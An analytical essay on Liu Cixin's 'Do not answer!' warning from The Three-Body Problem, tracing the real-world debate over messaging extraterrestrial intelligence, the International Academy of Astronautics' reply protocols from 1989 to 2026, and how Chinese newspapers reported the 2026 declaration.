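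Hiding is much easier to justify than killing. Ou proves that hiding is the better choice whenever some civilizations are hostile, broadcasting makes detection more likely, and the loss from destruction is large enough compared with the benefits of contact. Unseen neighbours make a strike riskier, but they strengthen the case for hiding, since each one is another possible attacker. The listener's advice therefore depends on some civilizations being hostile, but not on Luo's claim that everyone should shoot first. When Ou removed the hostile civilizations from the first simulation and made contact sufficiently rewarding, most of the remaining civilizations kept broadcasting.

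## How has the warning been used in the real debate about contacting aliens?

Liu wants people to be careful, though he does not offer his novels as predictions. In his postscript to the US edition of *The Three-Body Problem*, he points out that humans have destroyed whole civilizations on other continents, yet turn sentimental about the stars and assume that any aliens must be bound by a universal morality. He thinks people should save their kindness for each other, but toward the rest of the universe they should be "ever vigilant, and be ready to attribute the worst of intentions" (quoted in Discover's *China's 'Dark Forest' Answer to 'Star Wars' Optimism*).

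In his essay *The Worst of All Possible Universes* (2014), Liu calls science fiction a literature of possibilities and presents the universe of his trilogy as the darkest of countless possible ones. The Canadian novelist Robert Sawyer had attributed this darkness to China's history. Liu disagrees, because aliens in twentieth-century Chinese science fiction were mostly friends or patient teachers. He adds that humanity's position in the universe is more like that of Canada's indigenous peoples before Europeans arrived than that of modern Canada.

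The essay and the postscript are compatible, since people can guard against a disaster they don't expect, as they do when they insure their houses. But Liu goes further in the postscript and calls vigilance "without a doubt" the most responsible path. Whether he is right depends on what people would have to give up to be vigilant, and on whether vigilance means staying silent or only being careful about what to say.

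In *China could make first contact with aliens*, the journalist Ross Andersen writes that the Chinese Academy of Sciences invited Liu to see FAST, a 500-metre radio dish in Guizhou whose work includes listening for aliens. Andersen asked him how he would reply to a message from another civilization. According to the excerpt in Reactor, Liu said he would avoid giving too detailed an account of human history. "It's very dark," he explained, and it might make humans seem more threatening. Andersen objected that aliens who had watched Earth for long enough might already have seen the flashes of atomic bombs.

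Liu was asked how to reply, not whether to, so his answer doesn't show that he would. Still, although he wrote "Do not answer!", he discussed what to leave out of a reply. His advice fits the novel, where Earth's account of its own history alarms the princeps.

### Who cites the warning?

Researchers who bring Liu into the debate over METI mostly draw on something other than his warning. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller and the cognitive scientist Peter Todd read the novel in 2015 and were then invited to a conference on METI at the Arecibo telescope. The book inspired them to give a talk on the extreme risks of sending messages, which became a 2017 paper, *The Evolutionary Psychology of Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. They reason that intelligent species everywhere face similar problems, such as finding things, avoiding harm and signalling to others, so the habits that evolution produces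 in response might help us guess how aliens think. This argument does not depend on Liu's novel.

Nine critics of METI, including David Brin, James Benford and former US diplomat Michael Michaud, quoted Liu in a July 2017 statement, published as Centauri Dreams' *METI* (2017). They used his description of contact with aliens as "the greatest source of uncertainty for humanity's future", which is much milder than anything the listener writes. They also think aliens would be more likely to act against Earth because humans might become a threat than because they want its territory or resources. This view is close to the dark forest theory but quite unlike the Trisolarans' motive, which is to find somewhere to live.

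In their 2026 review, Vidal and colleagues describe a game-theory result much like Luo Ji's conclusion. They call it "Dark Forest" and cite Liu's fiction as the source of the name, but they do not mention the warning.

One likely reason is that the dispute over METI is about sending first messages, while the listener's advice is about replying. Even Andersen's plot summary goes straight from Ye's message to the invasion, omitting the warning and her reply. Rutkoff (2016) comes closer to the warning in *It Came From China!*, a magazine recommendation of the trilogy. After a false alarm about a signal from 94 light-years away, he asked whether humans should "call back" if such a signal were real. He thought anyone who had read about the Chinese scientist who did so "would keep silent forever."

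### The case for sending and answering

In *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, the Russian radio scientist Alexander Zaitsev makes the best-known argument for sending messages. He worked on the Cosmic Call, whose 1999 transmissions lasted 960 minutes and carried about a hundred times the energy of the three-minute Arecibo message. He argues that if every civilization only listens, nobody will ever hear anything and SETI is pointless. He calls the fear of transmitting "METI-phobia" and notes that powerful military radars have been revealing Earth's presence since the 1960s.

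His first point holds for deliberate messages, but astronomers also look for signs of technology that nobody meant to send, so civilizations that only listen could still find one another. His point is also an argument for somebody to transmit, and every civilization might prefer that somebody else took the risk.

Douglas Vakoch suggests in Nautilus that aliens may be watching Earth and waiting for a sign that humans want to talk. If they already know about us, he thinks, a message adds no danger and might win us friends. In a 2015 *New York Times* article, quoted by a reader commenting at Centauri Dreams, Seth Shostak refused to let "a paranoia based on nothing more than conjecture" restrict what our descendants may do. His objection to silence is fair, because critics of METI seldom explain what would make it safe to start sending messages.

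Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, writes the value of sending a message as

U = p⟨M⟩ − C

where p is the chance that aliens detect it, ⟨M⟩ is the expected value to humanity of their response, and C is the cost of sending. If p is one in a million and the message costs a million dollars, the response must be worth more than a trillion dollars on average to justify sending it. But ⟨M⟩ could also be negative, and then even a free message is a bad idea. Haqq-Misra argues that nobody can know whether ⟨M⟩ is positive or negative until someone actually detects aliens.

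Haqq-Misra tries to prove this by turning the question about aliens into the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can answer this for every program. The proof doesn't work, because Haqq-Misra shows that a solution to the halting problem would settle the question about aliens, and he needed to show the reverse. Many easy questions, such as whether 7 is a prime number, can also be rewritten as questions about whether a program stops, so rewriting a question this way doesn't show that it can't be answered.

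The informal claim is much more plausible. Astronomers who count planets and historians who study conquests won't learn what a particular civilization would do to us. But their evidence might still change our estimate of the odds, and people often have to act on such estimates.

Haqq-Misra describes three policies for people who don't know whether ⟨M⟩ is positive or negative. They can assume that contact would do harm and not transmit, or assume that it would do good and transmit when the price is acceptable. Or they can set ⟨M⟩ to zero, let anyone who will pay for messages send them, and suspend all messages as soon as somebody detects aliens, so that the world can discuss what to do. He also asks people who would put off any reply for hundreds or thousands of years, until humanity has matured, why they would search at all.

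Under the third policy, Ye could have sent her first message but not her reply. The two deserve different treatment partly because aliens are much more likely to notice a reply. In the equation, if p rises from one in a million to one in two, the aliens' response counts 500,000 times as much, whether good or bad. The warning also gave Ye evidence that no real astronomer has about the sign of ⟨M⟩.

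### One transmitter is enough

An equation with a single U models humanity as making one decision, but in the novel, one person with access to a transmitter decides for everyone. Cortellesi calls METI a commons problem because a few individuals may determine what happens to everybody.

Suppose that n stations could answer a signal, and that each has a chance q of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one replies is

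1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 100 stations each have a 1% chance of transmitting, the chance that at least one does is 63%. To lower that to 1%, each station's chance would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

Real stations would not be independent, because their staff would all be reading the same signal and the same news. If they all made the same decision, the chance of a reply would be only 1%. The real chance is probably somewhere between that and the figure for independent stations. But the stations that stay silent can't take back a reply that another has sent, and the sender will tend to be whoever thinks best of the aliens or, like Ye, worst of humans.

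Ye could decide alone because she hid the warning. If she had published it, other people could have argued with her or taken away her access to the antenna, but everyone else with a powerful transmitter would have known where to aim. Nautilus raises the same risk for a real detection, since anyone with a transmitter could send whatever they liked once the news broke. Liu told Andersen that first contact would lead to conflict between humans, if not a world war.

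Vakoch thinks an international decision is a nice idea but almost impossible to enforce, and he doubts that people would agree on what to say. Cortellesi also accepts that nobody can prevent unauthorized transmissions, and concludes that guidelines should be reasonable enough for people to want to follow them, which might persuade an impatient astronomer but not Ye.

### The rules on replies

SETI researchers had a rule against unauthorized replies long before Liu wrote the novel. The eighth principle of the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989) rules out any response "until appropriate international consultations have taken place." The Academy, a non-governmental body of space scientists and engineers, intended the declaration as a voluntary agreement among researchers, according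 to a position paper on the SETI League's site. Six international organizations endorsed it. In the novel, Ye sends her reply ten years before the declaration.

The 1989 declaration left the procedure for consultations to a separate agreement. The SETI committee of the International Academy of Astronautics proposed one in its *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1995). Under the draft, a United Nations committee would discuss whether to send a message and what to put in it, and the General Assembly would consider making the decision. Any message would be sent on behalf of all humankind, after the public had seen it. The SETI committee also asked states not to cooperate with anyone who ignored these principles, which covered first messages as well as replies. The Academy presented the draft to the UN in 2000. According to the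 nine critics at Centauri Dreams, the UN "noted the report and filed it."

Researchers also disagreed. In October 2006, according to Nautilus, the SETI committee passed a resolution that allowed people to transmit without international consultations. Michaud, who had helped establish the 1989 protocol, and John Billingham resigned in protest. After that, the committee kept to what most members could accept. Its 2010 revision of the protocol, reprinted in the SETI Institute's *Protocols for an ETI Signal Detection*, covers responses to confirmed signals but not first messages.

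A task group began work on a new version in 2022. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) reports that the clause on replies was still in dispute three years later. The draft of October 2024 used stronger wording than the 2010 text, and the draft of August 2025 offered a less stringent alternative. The group invited more than 350 people to comment on the August draft and received 30 responses. Most were favourable, but 30 is too few to show what the whole field thinks. In September the group settled on the wording that the Academy later adopted.

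A warning against replying appears in Principle 7 of the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, dated 1 June 2026. Under this principle, SETI practitioners should cooperate with international consultations, held through the UN and other broadly representative bodies, on whether to respond and what to say. "Pending the outcome of such consultations, no reply should be sent."

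| Text | What should happen before a reply | First messages (METI) |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 declaration | International consultations take place | Not covered |
| 1995 draft | Consultations take place, and the UN General Assembly considers making the decision | Covered |
| 2010 declaration | Signatories seek the "guidance and consent" of a body such as the UN | Not covered |
| 2026 declaration | Consultations reach an outcome | Expressly excluded |

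The new rule is weaker than the old one in some ways and stronger in another. In 2010 the signatories promised that they "will not respond" without first seeking consent. The 2026 version uses "should" instead of "will" and doesn't mention consent. But someone could have kept the 2010 promise by asking for consent and then replying before an answer came, whereas now they should wait for the result. The Academy also dropped signatories because, Garrett and colleagues explain, the task group wanted everyone in the field to share responsibility for the principles. The rule now covers more people, but no particular observatory has promised to obey it.

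The declaration has a footnote excluding messages sent before anyone has confirmed a signal, so it would cover Ye's reply but not her first message. By hiding the warning, she would also have ignored the principles on checking and reporting a detection. Following those principles would raise the problem of secrecy again, because discoverers should promptly publish a confirmed detection with its data, which would give every other station what it needs to answer.

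As in 1989, the Academy has left the procedure for consultations to a separate agreement. *SETI and Democracy* (2020) discusses what such a process might involve and what could make people see it as legitimate. Until these questions are answered, the rule is mainly a request to wait before replying. The listener also asked for no reply, but he never suggested that a committee might later allow one.

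### How the Chinese press read the new rule

In China, the new declaration brought the warning into the news. On 10 June the Hangzhou newspaper Dushi Kuaibao put "Do not answer!" in its headline three times and retold Ye's story. Its reporters thought the rule on replies looked less like a defence against aliens than against our own people, which describes the problem Ye poses well. They also wondered whether the scientists had read Liu, and called the novel ahead of its time. But the rule dates from 1989, 17 years before the novel began appearing as a serial in 2006.

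Beijing Daily got the history right a week later. It reported that many people online had immediately thought of the novel and that the topic was soon trending. But its wording is stronger than the Academy's. The headline calls "do not answer" an iron law, and the article says the Academy is "strictly forbidding" any reply before consultations. The article also describes the Arecibo message and the plaques and records on the Pioneer and Voyager spacecraft as violations by today's standards, although none of them answered a signal and the declaration does not cover first messages.

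On 25 June CCTV News, the state broadcaster's news service, opened its report with the warning and told readers it had become reality. It reported that no country, institution or individual has the right to reply without consultation among all humanity, and that the UN must first reach a consensus. The Academy cannot take that right away from a country, and its principles are addressed to people and organizations that take part in SETI. It also does not require consensus in 2026, although the 1995 draft called for recommendations that reflected one.

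CCTV also contrasts the real rule with the fictional warning, which it describes as a weak civilization's desperate attempt to protect itself. But in the novel, the warning comes from the strong civilization, and the sender is protecting someone else.

Newspapers also changed the reason for the rule. Beijing Daily presents the safety of Earth as the declaration's most important purpose. The Academy doesn't mention hostile aliens in the declaration, and much of it concerns how to check a signal and tell the public. In IFLScience's *Global Post-Detection Protocols for Disclosing Alien Life* (2026), Michael Garrett, who chairs the SETI committee, explained the update by pointing to an information environment "vastly more complex than it was in 2010". Neither the declaration nor Garrett and colleagues' account of drafting it refers to Liu.

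Both Chinese outlets defend the rule but reject the dark forest theory. Wu Ji, a space scientist and member of the Academy, told CCTV News that human civilization has outgrown the stage of mutual killing. Even if that is true of humans, Luo Ji's argument is about what other civilizations might do to them.

Beijing Daily has better objections. Space is so empty that civilizations can hardly threaten each other quickly, and a war between stars would take enormous resources for very uncertain gains. Repeated exchanges over a long time might also reduce hostility. These points don't make replying safe, and Beijing Daily doesn't claim they do. It argues that treating an enemy as a friend could get people killed, whereas the opposite mistake would only lose a friendship.

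Its last objection is that if a civilization is capable of interstellar war and has not destroyed itself, it has probably become too ethical to start one. Ye believed much the same about the Trisolarans. But a civilization could also survive by making its own people obedient and treating others ruthlessly, as the Trisolarans did.
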